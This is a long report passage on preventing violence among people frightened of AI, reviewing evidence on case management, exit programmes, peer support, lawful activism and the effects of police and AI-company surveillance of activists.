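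In such a conversation, Amir, a moderator who has met Ruth twice, might phone her the evening after her post. He asks about her day instead of starting with the rule she broke. She says a bill had stalled and she had sat up looking at her daughter's school photos. He says that he is frightened too, which is true. Then he asks what she thinks would happen in the month after somebody burned down a lab. Thinking aloud, she gets as far as the company reopening and her daughter seeing her on the news. Amir says that hurting people is wrong whatever it achieves, and that he would call the police if she ever told him she was going to do it. She says she would want him to. They agree to speak again on Sunday. Nobody has tested this conversation, and one phone call will not end Ruth's fear, but Amir has learned more from it than from anything she posted.

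### Advertisements for people who are searching

Redirection is for people who are already looking for extremist material. An organisation buys search advertisements so that anyone who types certain phrases sees a link to help beside the results. The link leads to a page that invites the person to get in touch.

Life After Hate, an American charity that helps people leave violent far-right groups, paid a company called Moonshot to run advertisements on Google between August 2021 and January 2022. DeMichele, Cook and colleagues (2023) report the results in *FY2020 Targeted Violence and Terrorism Prevention Grant Evaluations*. Google displayed the advertisements 60,862 times, and people clicked on them 891 times, staying on the page for an average of 22 seconds. Six people contacted Life After Hate, or about one for every 10,000 times an advertisement was displayed.

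The 891 clicks show only that the advertisement interested somebody. A student writing an essay on white supremacists types the same phrases as a person thinking of joining them. It is also unclear how many people were involved, because the evaluation describes a figure of about 17,000 once as individuals and once as "indicators of risk". The six contacts are a better measure, though they count requests for help and not people who turned away from violence. A trial could show the advertisement to a random half of searchers and compare how many in each half asked for help. That would test whether the advertisement leads people to ask for help, but not whether the help works.

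Reaching six people may still be worth the money if nothing else would have reached them. But redirection depends on having staff to respond to the people who make contact. Life After Hate's caseworkers had too much to do, so the organisation twice asked Moonshot to pause the campaign.

An AI risk group probably doesn't need to buy advertisements to reach frightened people, because they already come to its website and chat server. It could put a link saying "Struggling with this?" at the top of both, leading to a short page with a crisis line, a way to reach a volunteer and the date of the next social evening. Almost everyone who clicks will be sad or scared, not dangerous. The group doesn't need to track who they are, and it should judge the page by how many people get a reply.

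### A caseworker for one person

Many governments assign a mentor, counsellor or caseworker to a person who seems at risk, an approach known as case management. In Britain's Channel programme, a panel from several agencies decides whether a person needs support and tailors it to them. In Denmark's Aarhus model, police and social services work together and can offer a mentor. A case usually starts with a referral and an assessment, followed by a plan, months of meetings, progress reviews and a decision to close it.

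Nobody has shown that case management reduces violence. Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2024), in the Campbell review *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, looked for experiments or studies with strong comparisons and found none. They also examined eight reviews of work against other kinds of violence, where the results for mentoring and family-based therapy were mixed. Case management may still work, but it is hard to test because few of its clients would ever have attacked anyone, and it is hard to deny help to a comparison group of people who may be dangerous.

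Programmes in Britain and Germany may have few clients who are close to violence. One study of Channel, the British programme, found that areas applied different thresholds and that "a large number" of cases fell short of the official one. At KOMPASS, a German counselling centre, about 3% of clients showed threatening signs, which would be about two of the 67 clients covered by an evaluation there. A programme with similar clients could report that 97% of them never threatened anyone, even if it had no effect.

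Lewis and colleagues found 47 studies of how programmes run, most of them interviews with staff and clients. The factors raised most often were cooperation between agencies (34 studies) and staff expertise (23). Some studies also stressed trust between clients and staff, which is closer to what volunteers can offer. Ten discussed matching clients with practitioners who resemble them or know their background. Prisoners in Norway said that a good mentor listened, believed in them, and behaved differently from a prison officer or a relative. In Germany, nearly all the young people in an aftercare scheme said they had joined only because they already knew and trusted the staff from prison. This suggests that a nervous member of an AI risk group may be more likely to see a counsellor if a friend goes along to the first appointment.

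Frequent contact may also help. In two Australian programmes, clients who met staff more often made more progress. But this finding is based on only 20 clients, and people who are already changing may be more willing to attend. Having to start several services at once may also overwhelm clients.

Opinions differ on whether the person who offers support should also judge the danger. In Austria, staff of the organisation DERAD both assessed prisoners for the authorities and counselled them. Evaluators concluded that this damaged both jobs, partly because the prisoners had nobody they could talk to in confidence. A Dutch team combined the roles on purpose, believing that staff who know a client well assess him better. A volunteer group has good reason to separate the roles. If Jo is the friend who drives Marek to meetings, Ines and Colin should decide whether to report him. Jo still has to tell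 them about anything that suggests violence, and Marek should know that.

### Leaving a violent group

Exit programmes help people who already belong to a violent movement. Practitioners distinguish disengagement, which means giving up the group and its violence, from deradicalization, which means giving up the beliefs. EXIT Sweden, at the Fryshuset youth centre, employs former right-wing extremists as coaches for people leaving the white power movement. Lewis and colleagues' review includes a study of the programme based on observation and 21 interviews with 15 staff and clients. The study can describe the experience of leaving but can't give a success rate.

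A former police detective and a former neo-Nazi leader set up EXIT-Germany in 2000. Its *We Provide Ways Out Of Extremism* reports that the programme had helped over 800 people by 2022, about 3% of whom relapsed.

The figure is impressive, but it lacks a comparison with similar people who had no help. People who contact an exit programme already want to leave, and some would have managed it alone. The figure also depends on who counts as a client. EXIT-Germany considers an exit complete only once the person has critically reassessed their old beliefs, so people who dropped out halfway may not be counted. For example, 1,000 people might phone a programme and 500 finish it. If 15 of those who finish and 200 of those who drop out return to the movement, the programme can truthfully advertise a relapse rate of 3%, although 21.5% of the people who phoned went back.

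EXIT-Germany also says that a German government study found it did better than the domestic intelligence service's own programme. The comparison is limited because people choose which programme to approach, and those who would phone an intelligence service may differ from those who would phone a charity run by a former neo-Nazi. *Security and Cooperation* (2026), a German policy paper, says that people with a rigid right-wing extremist outlook rarely use the ordinary exit counselling centres. It puts the number of right-wing extremists in Germany who are willing to use violence at about 15,300. EXIT-Germany's 800 people over 22 years average about 36 a year.

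DeMichele and colleagues studied Life After Hate, whose exit service had 156 clients, some of them relatives and friends of extremists. Clients attended 2,151 sessions, an average of about 14 each, with a range from one to 78. Before a reorganisation most clients came only once, and afterwards most stayed for at least six months. The charity's records system lost so much information that nobody could tell how the clients fared. *FY2020 Targeted Violence and Terrorism Prevention (TVTP) Grant Evaluation* (DeMichele, Zablocka and colleagues, 2023), a companion volume, confirms that the researchers tested outcomes only for the charity's training of professionals.

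The charity's own account of one client shows how much work an exit can take. The client, a former member of a white supremacist gang, told his mentor that he was watching videos of mass killings and fantasising about committing one. He was hardly sleeping and had started taking drugs again. A social worker assessed him within a day. The charity helped him find somewhere else to live, got him into treatment for drug use and mental illness, and contacted him at least daily for the first few weeks. He now says the fantasies have stopped. No volunteer group could provide this level of support, and organisers who hear something similar should not try to provide it themselves.

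Prison can make it harder to leave extremism. CNA's *What Works* (2026) reports interviews with 17 American extremists about returning to ordinary life. Six had spent long periods in solitary confinement, which they linked to anxiety and depression, and most of them had no consistent mental health care. Three described hate as an addiction that certain people and places could set off again. If a member of an AI risk group went to prison for an attack and later wanted company, his old friends would do better to invite him for a walk than to restore his account on the group's server.

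### Distress about AI

Exit programmes assume that the person belongs to an organisation they should leave. The people in the known AI cases were mostly isolated, and some were in obvious distress. Daniel Moreno-Gama's lawyer has described a mental health crisis, and his parents said he had recently begun to have mental health problems and had never harmed anyone, according to KRDO. These claims come from people on his side, and no court has assessed them. But if his lawyer's dates are right, he had been seeing a psychiatrist for about two months before the attack, so friends still need to pay attention after someone is referred to a professional.

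AI risk groups already give some informal support. One of Stop AI's activists used to tell Sam Kirchner to take a breath, and local groups give people company. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* records that after Kirchner vanished, his colleagues asked him in a public message, "Please let us know you're okay." The message was kind, but the lines addressed to him didn't say whom he should call. After the attack, PauseAI stressed that Moreno-Gama had "received no support from us". It meant that it had not backed him, but he also had little contact with anyone there who might have helped him.

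If any AI risk group has evaluated peer support or counselling for distress about AI, the results are not widely known, so the evidence has to come from other fields. One case suggests that counsellors can build trust by taking a person's main interest seriously. GIFCT's *Addressing Youth Radicalization and Mobilization* (2026), a report by an industry-funded body that works against terrorism online, describes an autistic teenager who became intensely interested in Islam and ended up in online spaces linked to Islamic State. The programme working with him brought in a former extremist who could discuss the religion in depth, and practitioners thought this was the main reason the boy came to trust the former extremist. This is a single case reported by the people who ran the programme, but it is consistent with what Lewis and colleagues found about matching.

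A counsellor who tells a frightened member that AI is only a computer program, or that he has watched too many films, will probably not see him again, and the member may conclude that nobody outside the movement will listen. The counsellor doesn't have to agree with him about AI to help with sleep, isolation and what he does with the next ten years. Doctors similarly help patients live with a frightening prognosis without arguing about the odds at each appointment. Agreeing with everything is also a mistake. If a member believes he alone can prevent extinction, a counsellor should question that belief, even one who is also worried about AI.

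Organisers could ask a few local therapists how they would treat a client whose fear many scientists share, and keep a list of those who give sensible answers. Giving these therapists a one-page note on what members believe would save a client from spending his first appointment explaining it. Organisers should also tell members that a therapist may have to break confidentiality if a client threatens someone, though the rules vary from place to place.

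GIFCT's participants suggested AI chatbots, which could answer young people when no caseworker is awake. An AI risk group should probably not use them, since some members would be insulted and others would suspect surveillance. Volunteers in different time zones could cover the same hours. GIFCT's practitioners found that cutting a lonely person's time online was less useful than replacing a harmful online community with a better one.

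Organisers could test their support calls fairly cheaply. If more people ask for a weekly call than the volunteers can handle, the organisers can draw lots for who starts now and who starts in eight weeks, then give both groups the same short questionnaire about distress at the end of the eight weeks. With about 63 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized improvement of half a standard deviation. Anyone in danger should get help at once and stay out of the draw. The trial would show whether the calls make people feel better, which is worth knowing even though it would not measure any effect on violence.

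### What to offer and what to refer

Volunteers can do a lot for someone who is only frightened, and much less for someone who is close to violence.

| Situation | What volunteers can offer | Who else should be involved |
|---|---|---|
| New member, no sign of trouble | A warning about taunts, an invitation to something in person | Nobody |
| Frightened, exhausted or sleeping badly | A weekly call, meals, time off from campaigning | A doctor or therapist, if it lasts more than a few weeks |
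| Starting to think violence may be right | Repeated private talks with one person they trust | A therapist who will take the fear seriously |
| Thinking about suicide | Company until help arrives | A crisis line or the emergency services |
| Already in a circle that approves of violence | One friend who stays in touch | An exit programme or other professionals |
| Preparing an attack | Nothing that delays the call | The police |

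EXIT-Germany and Life After Hate specialise in the far right, and no established exit programme seems to exist for people who turn to violence out of fear of AI. EXIT-Germany belongs to a network that also counsels the relatives of foreign fighters, so such organisations can extend their work to other causes. An AI risk group could phone the nearest programme now to ask whether it would accept such a person, before a case arises. Relatives and friends can also ask for help. Of the 118 Life After Hate clients whose records the evaluators could examine, 47 were family members, and 15% of the friends and family had recently had suicidal thoughts.

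Even modest support takes a lot of time. If 1% of a server with 20,000 members wanted help, and each person needed 14 sessions, the average for Life After Hate's clients, that would take 2,800 sessions, more than the charity delivered during its whole grant. Volunteers should therefore offer regular company rather than anything that resembles therapy, and limit how many people each of them looks after. Life After Hate also opened an online forum where clients and families could support each other, but it fell quiet after staff focused on individual sessions. A support channel that nobody has time to answer may be worse than none, because someone who writes there at their lowest moment will take the silence personally.

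Volunteers need support too. Thirteen studies in Lewis and colleagues' review dealt with supervision, and social workers in Norway said they needed it. Two people can share each case, which gives them a second opinion and some protection if the member later accuses one of them of wrongdoing. An organiser outside the case can ask them every fortnight how they are coping, and take over if they are struggling. Some caseworkers in the review were afraid to close a case because they might have misjudged it. A volunteer will feel this fear more strongly when the member is a friend, so it helps to agree at the start that the weekly calls will run for three months and that the friendship can continue afterwards.

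## Lawful ways to act, and the effect of surveillance

Amir's phone call may steady Ruth for an evening, but she still expects AI to kill her daughter, and sooner or later she will want to do something about it. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, PauseAI wrote that people who are afraid for their future look for ways to act, and that it gives them a peaceful and democratic one. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI said much the same. If they are right, some people who would otherwise turn to violence write letters or block a doorway instead.

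Some critics claim the opposite, that lawful activism can lead people towards violence. Terrorism researchers call this the conveyor belt. On this view, a petition leads to a march, the march leads to a blockade, and each act makes the next one easier. The two claims could be true of different people, so organisers need to know which happens more often.

### Activism as a first step

Sam Kirchner is the critics' best example. He protested alongside PauseAI US, then blocked doors with Stop AI, then allegedly punched a colleague and gave up on nonviolence. Daniel Moreno-Gama is a weaker example, because PauseAI says he went to no events and joined no campaigns. Gill and colleagues found that many lone attackers in other movements had dealings with a pressure group before they acted. But that finding doesn't show how many activists become attackers, which is what an organiser needs to know.

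In a 2009 study, Moskalenko and McCauley found that willingness to campaign and willingness to use violence were related but distinct, so a person could be very willing to campaign and quite unwilling to hurt anyone. They surveyed students in the United States and Ukraine and a national sample of Americans. One set of questions asked whether people would join an organisation that fights for their group's rights, give it money, volunteer for it, or travel an hour to a rally. The other asked whether they would keep supporting such an organisation if it sometimes broke the law or used violence, and whether they would attack police they saw beating members of their group.

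The Campbell review of risk factors later put the correlation between willingness to campaign and willingness to be violent at .44, which means that one explains about a fifth (.19) of the variation in the other. That is large enough to matter, but it can't show that the campaigning came first. Part of the link may also come from the survey questions. A Stop AI volunteer who approves of sit-ins would say yes to supporting a group that breaks the law, even if they didn't want to hurt anybody.

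Even comparing actual attacks by campaigners and non-campaigners could mislead, because desperate people may be more likely to campaign. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people who fear extinction from AI, 1,000 are desperate. Half of the desperate people and a tenth of the others join a campaign, which makes 1,400 campaigners (500 + 900). The example assumes that only desperate people carry out attacks, and that their risk of doing so is two in a thousand if they don't campaign and one in a thousand if they do. On average, there would be 0.5 attackers among the campaigners, or one per 2,800 people, and one among the 8,600 non-campaigners. The campaigners would look about three times as dangerous, even though campaigning halved the risk for the desperate people who joined.

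Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* uses the climate movement as a counterexample to the conveyor belt theory. Climate activists have warned the public for decades that civilisation is at stake, without anything like a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. This is reasonable evidence that a frightening message and a mass movement don't reliably produce violence. It is weaker evidence that the movement prevented violence, since nobody knows what frightened people would have done without it.

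### Whether campaigning replaces violence

Researchers have mostly tested substitution by comparing countries. In a 2017 study of 149 countries between 1981 and 2006, James Piazza found more domestic terrorism where governments used kinds of repression that close off nonviolent ways of taking part in politics. In a 2012 paper on dictatorships, Aksoy, Carter and Wright found that domestic terrorist groups were most likely to emerge where opposition parties existed but had no elected legislature to sit in.

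These studies support the general idea, but they compare political systems, and most members of AI risk groups already live in democracies. These members have lawful ways to act, so the question is whether they think using them is worthwhile. PauseAI has acknowledged that some frightened people feel disempowered and have lost faith in the democratic process.

*If Youth Are Given the Chance*, a 2018 study by the aid organisation Mercy Corps, comes closer to testing what a programme can do. It covered young people in Somalia, some of whom had gained a place in secondary school. Some of the students also took part in civic projects, such as campaigns they ran in their own communities.

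| | Took part in political violence | Supported political violence |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling alone | About 16% less likely | About 11% more likely |
| Schooling with civic projects | About 14% less likely | About 20% less likely |

One possible reading is that school made young people more aware of what was wrong with their country, and the civic projects gave them something to do about it. Aid workers often cite the study as evidence for giving young people a voice, but the civic projects mainly affected support for violence. They made hardly any difference to taking part in it, which is what the substitution claim is about, and schooling alone did about as well there (16% against 14%). The study also relied on self-reports, Mercy Corps did not assign the young people at random, and a Somali student deciding whether to join an armed group is in a very different position from a programmer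 in Utrecht.

No study seems to have shown that someone on the way to violence stopped because they took up lawful campaigning. Researchers can't see what the same person would have done without the campaigning. The closest example is Ellefsen and Busher's account of the early Huntingdon campaign, when some animal rights militants put their energy into protest camps and blockades and did less damage for a while.

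PauseAI could test part of the claim. In mid-2026 about two hundred people a month applied to volunteer, more than it could take in. It could randomly choose which applicants get a call and a first task this month and which get them next month, and have an outside university send both groups the 2009 questions at the end of the first month. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 people in each group, which is less than two months of applications. Anyone who seemed to be in trouble would get a call straight away. The test would measure intentions, which are a proxy for behavior, but it would provide the first direct evidence about the people the claim describes.

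PauseAI's claim remains plausible but unproven. The conveyor belt theory is no better supported, and a group that stopped its marches because of it would leave its members afraid and with nothing to do about their fear.

### What draws people to a lawful route

Moreno-Gama wrote on PauseAI's server that it was time to act. The server was full of people who agreed with him, but their agreement did not give him anything to do. Lawful action seems more likely to keep someone like him involved if it gives him a specific task, some sign that it worked, and people to do it with. No experiment has separated the effects of these three things, and the evidence for them comes from studies of despair and isolation and from organisers' reports.

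A good first task for a newcomer is to call a particular legislator's office before a hearing, using a number he has been given, and then tell a named person how it went. The call takes ten minutes, and the person expecting to hear about it has a reason to get in touch if the newcomer goes quiet. "Raise awareness" is a poor first task because nobody can tell when it is finished.

Progress is harder to offer, because a worldwide treaty may take years, if it comes at all. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains AI risk to the public, told Transformer that the job was to persuade people that "they can make a difference", not that superintelligence is bad. His own past remarks show what such outreach should avoid. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk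 to the labs and burn them down. He said he regretted the words.

Campaigners against data centers have had the clearest results. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) cites a research firm's finding that hundreds of local opposition groups were active in 42 American states by the end of 2025. In the spring, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed local politicians who had approved a data center, according to The Week's *AI*, which valued the projects stopped or delayed over two years at $64 billion. Political Wire reported in November that voters had sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. AI policy has also progressed. The law firm Morrison Foerster described an Illinois law, signed in July, as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers.

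Organisers can point to these results when a member says that nothing ever works, as long as they don't overstate them. Ruth may answer that the chips meant for Missouri will go somewhere else, and she may be right. But the Festus vote shows that people with no money or connections can remove an official in a few months, which is a better answer to "nobody in power will listen" than a slogan about hope.

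The Soufan Center expects local elections to be a main outlet for nonviolent resistance to AI, but warns that they could also become a "pressure cooker" for violence against candidates who support data centers. Some of the most threatening talk it found online concerned local decisions. Councillors usually have no bodyguards, and their addresses are often easy to find. An AI risk group that sends members to a council meeting should tell them to speak at the meeting and stay away from anyone's home. It should also thank councillors who listen, even if they then vote the other way.

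Companionship may matter most to people who, like the invented Owen, come for friendship. A march through San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Transformer reported that they were mostly men and nearly all white. Their signs were full of inside jokes, and someone who arrives alone and doesn't get the jokes may go home lonelier than he came. Groups can help at no cost by asking each regular to look after one newcomer.

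### Official interest in "anti-tech extremism"

In May 2026, WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centers, the offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into* says the documents show the agencies shifting attention toward what they call "anti-technology extremists". According to Tom's Hardware, analysts at a New York bureau wrote that within five years AI might fuel large protests that turn into civil unrest and extremist violence. Tom's Hardware adds that the analysts seem to have put various ideologies, ordinary worries and even online trolling in one broad category.

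That category would cover Moreno-Gama, if prosecutors are right about him, but also a nurse marching against automation and a teenager joking about robots. An analyst who counts all of them will find a large and growing threat, because many people are annoyed by AI and their number is growing.

Police have blurred the line between lawful activism and crime elsewhere. 404 Media obtained fusion center bulletins on opponents of Flock, a company whose cameras read number plates. In them, analysts tried to link people who campaign against the cameras to people who smash them. A few real connections may exist, but a bulletin sent to police forces across a state leads thousands of officers to associate a lawful opinion with a crime.

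### Anthropic's monitoring

AI companies watch their critics too. In September 2026 the reporter Daniel Boguslaw wrote in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists and predict incidents. He based this on a job advertisement, a podcast and earlier newspaper reports.

The job was for an intelligence specialist who would "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats around the world, including geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism and hostile governments. On the podcast, recorded in 2025, a security manager said an executive was visiting a large city when a protest there was moved to an earlier time. Samdesk, a firm that sells alerts about developing events, gave the company about an hour's notice, and the company's staff took the executive into a hotel through the service entrance. Another manager spoke of moving toward "predictive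 and preventative" work on threats.

Anthropic did not reply to Boguslaw. In July, it told The Wall Street Journal that it follows worrying behaviour through a "person-of-interest process" to notice early when the behaviour escalates. The Journal also reported that Anthropic's security staff were already tracking several people involved in incidents the company reported to police.

The text of Tech Times UK's *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) is more cautious than its headline. It points out that none of this shows that the company has a system that can predict who will commit a crime, or that it investigated anyone at that protest. There is also no evidence that the company used its own AI, Claude, to watch the protest. Knowing when a march starts is ordinary security work. The advertisement is more troubling because it lists activism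 alongside terrorism without saying what kind of activism. A volunteer who reads it can't tell whether the company would open a file on her for writing a critical article.

The most debatable case concerns a man who told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic told the San Francisco police that he was going to kill everyone at the company, but it refused to show them the messages, citing its own policy. Police made no arrest, and the man later told The San Francisco Standard that he had been joking. Reporting him was reasonable, since he had named a weapon and a target, but withholding his words is much harder to defend because it left the police with only the company's summary to judge whether he sounded serious.

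Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University. He says that a company that stays silent may be liable if a crime follows, and that the more people hate AI companies, the more those companies will report people who don't deserve it.

### The security case

These companies have reason to worry. On 15 April, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee through a door into Anthropic's lobby. He showed a guard an envelope marked with an executive's name and said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Nobody was hurt. The Currency carried the opening of the Journal's story, which drew on records of the incident. A guard who had never heard of the man would not have known whether he was a threat, a witness to one,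 or very unwell.

Failing to report a possible threat can also lead to deaths. Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user, but the company's leaders decided the risk was not "credible and imminent" and banned the account without telling the police. Eight months later, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The case had nothing to do with opposition to AI, and local police already knew of other worrying behaviour. But a reporting threshold that requires an imminent attack will miss people who are still months away from one.

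Moreno-Gama may have given a public warning sign that monitoring can catch. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) says that months before the attack he reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives in a podcast interview, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. If the report is accurate, it fits badly with his lawyer's description of him as a man who argued for peaceful measures. PauseAI's moderators would not have heard the remark unless they happened to listen to that podcast, but a company that searches for threats against its executives might have found it.

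All of this supports monitoring people who have made threats much more than it supports monitoring everyone who protests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company watches 10,000 campaigners, two of whom are future attackers, and stops 30% of the attacks. It prevents 0.6 attacks, but that benefit disappears if being watched pushes six in every 100,000 of the others into violence (0.6 ÷ 9,998). If the company instead watches only 100 people who have made threats, one of whom is a future attacker, and again stops 30%, the backlash would have to reach about three in every 1,000 to cancel the benefit (0.3 ÷ 99), a rate about fifty times as high. Nobody could measure a backlash of six in 100,000, which is a reason for caution about broad monitoring, since it could do more harm than good without anyone being able to tell.

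### What repression does to movements

Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, wants better protection for executives, researchers and infrastructure. He also says that campaigners for regulation should not be treated as extremists, because ignoring or repressing their concerns may escalate their grievances, and framing those concerns as a security threat "amplifies the narratives of the most radical factions". Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who has written about AI as a cause of political violence, also warns that treating opposition to AI as a security problem would probably speed up escalation. According to The Soufan Center's summary, he adds that as executives tighten their security, angry people may turn to unprotected targets, such as local officials.

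Two studies have tested how government measures affect political violence, though not among critics of AI. LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009, *Criminology*) estimated how the risk of a new attack changed after each of six well-known British measures against political violence in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992. Overall, they found more support for backlash than for deterrence, and only a large military operation in 1972 clearly reduced attacks. Dugan and Chenoweth (2012) compared repressive and conciliatory Israeli government actions toward Palestinians between 1987 and 2004. Conciliatory actions were generally followed by less terrorism, and repressive ones by no change or an increase.

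Having an analyst read Discord is very different from putting soldiers on the streets of Belfast, so these studies are better evidence for the direction of the risk than for its size. Governments also tend to crack down when violence is already rising, which makes repression look worse than it is.

The New York Police Department's monitoring of Muslims after 2001 is a closer match, because it was mostly quiet observation of lawful activity. Officers and informants visited mosques, cafes and student groups and wrote down what people talked about. In 2012 the commander in charge testified that reports from the unit that mapped these communities had not produced a single lead since he arrived in 2006. The following year, a legal clinic and its partners published interviews showing that people had stopped discussing politics in mosques and student clubs and had grown suspicious of newcomers.

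An AI risk group would lose a good deal if the same thing happened to it. Members can't argue with a view that nobody dares to express. A frightened group suspects a lonely newcomer who asks odd questions about violence of being an informant, when he is the person it most needs to talk to. People who distrust the police also don't call them when they are worried about a friend.

### Dealing with police and companies

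A group can reduce the demand for surveillance by volunteering the information that outsiders legitimately need. If the organisers of that protest had told the police and the hotel that it would start an hour early, nobody would have had to buy the information. PauseAI has said that it welcomes scrutiny and has nothing to hide. That is the right attitude toward its plans, but not toward its members' names and private conversations.

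| Information | Police | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Time, route and a steward's phone number for a march | Yes | Yes |
| The words and behaviour of a member who meets the group's published threshold for reporting | Yes | Yes, if its staff may be in danger |
| Who attends, or who holds extreme opinions | No | No |
| Membership records and private messages | Only when the law compels it and a lawyer has checked | No |

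Members should be able to read this table before they join. They will tolerate a group that calls the police about a threat if it told them in advance that it would and it refuses all other requests. The yearly count of reports can include how often police or companies asked for information and how often the group refused.

The same two contacts who take reports from members can deal with the police and company security staff, ideally meeting each of them once before anything has gone wrong. In return, they can ask a company to publish its criteria for putting people on its watchlist, stop counting lawful protest as a threat, delete names after a fixed period, and give people a way to challenge mistakes. They can also ask it to provide a person's exact words when it reports them. Companies may refuse, but these requests are modest, and a company that says the public doesn't trust it has something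 to gain by agreeing.

Organisers should assume that somebody outside the group reads the open channels, and tell members so. They should not hunt for informants, because accusing the wrong person can ruin a friendship or drive out somebody fragile, and a real informant does no harm if all he hears is people planning to hand out leaflets. If anyone urges violence or offers to supply a weapon, the contacts call the police. They don't need to work out whether the person is an extremist or an undercover officer, because the right response is the same.

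In the week before a march, for example, an analyst at an AI company writes to Ines asking who is coming. Ines replies with the start time, the route, a rough headcount and Colin's phone number, but says she can't share names. She adds that she would ring the same day if she ever worried that somebody meant to hurt the company's staff, and asks for a number that someone answers at night. Then she posts both emails in the members' channel, with the analyst's name and phone number removed.
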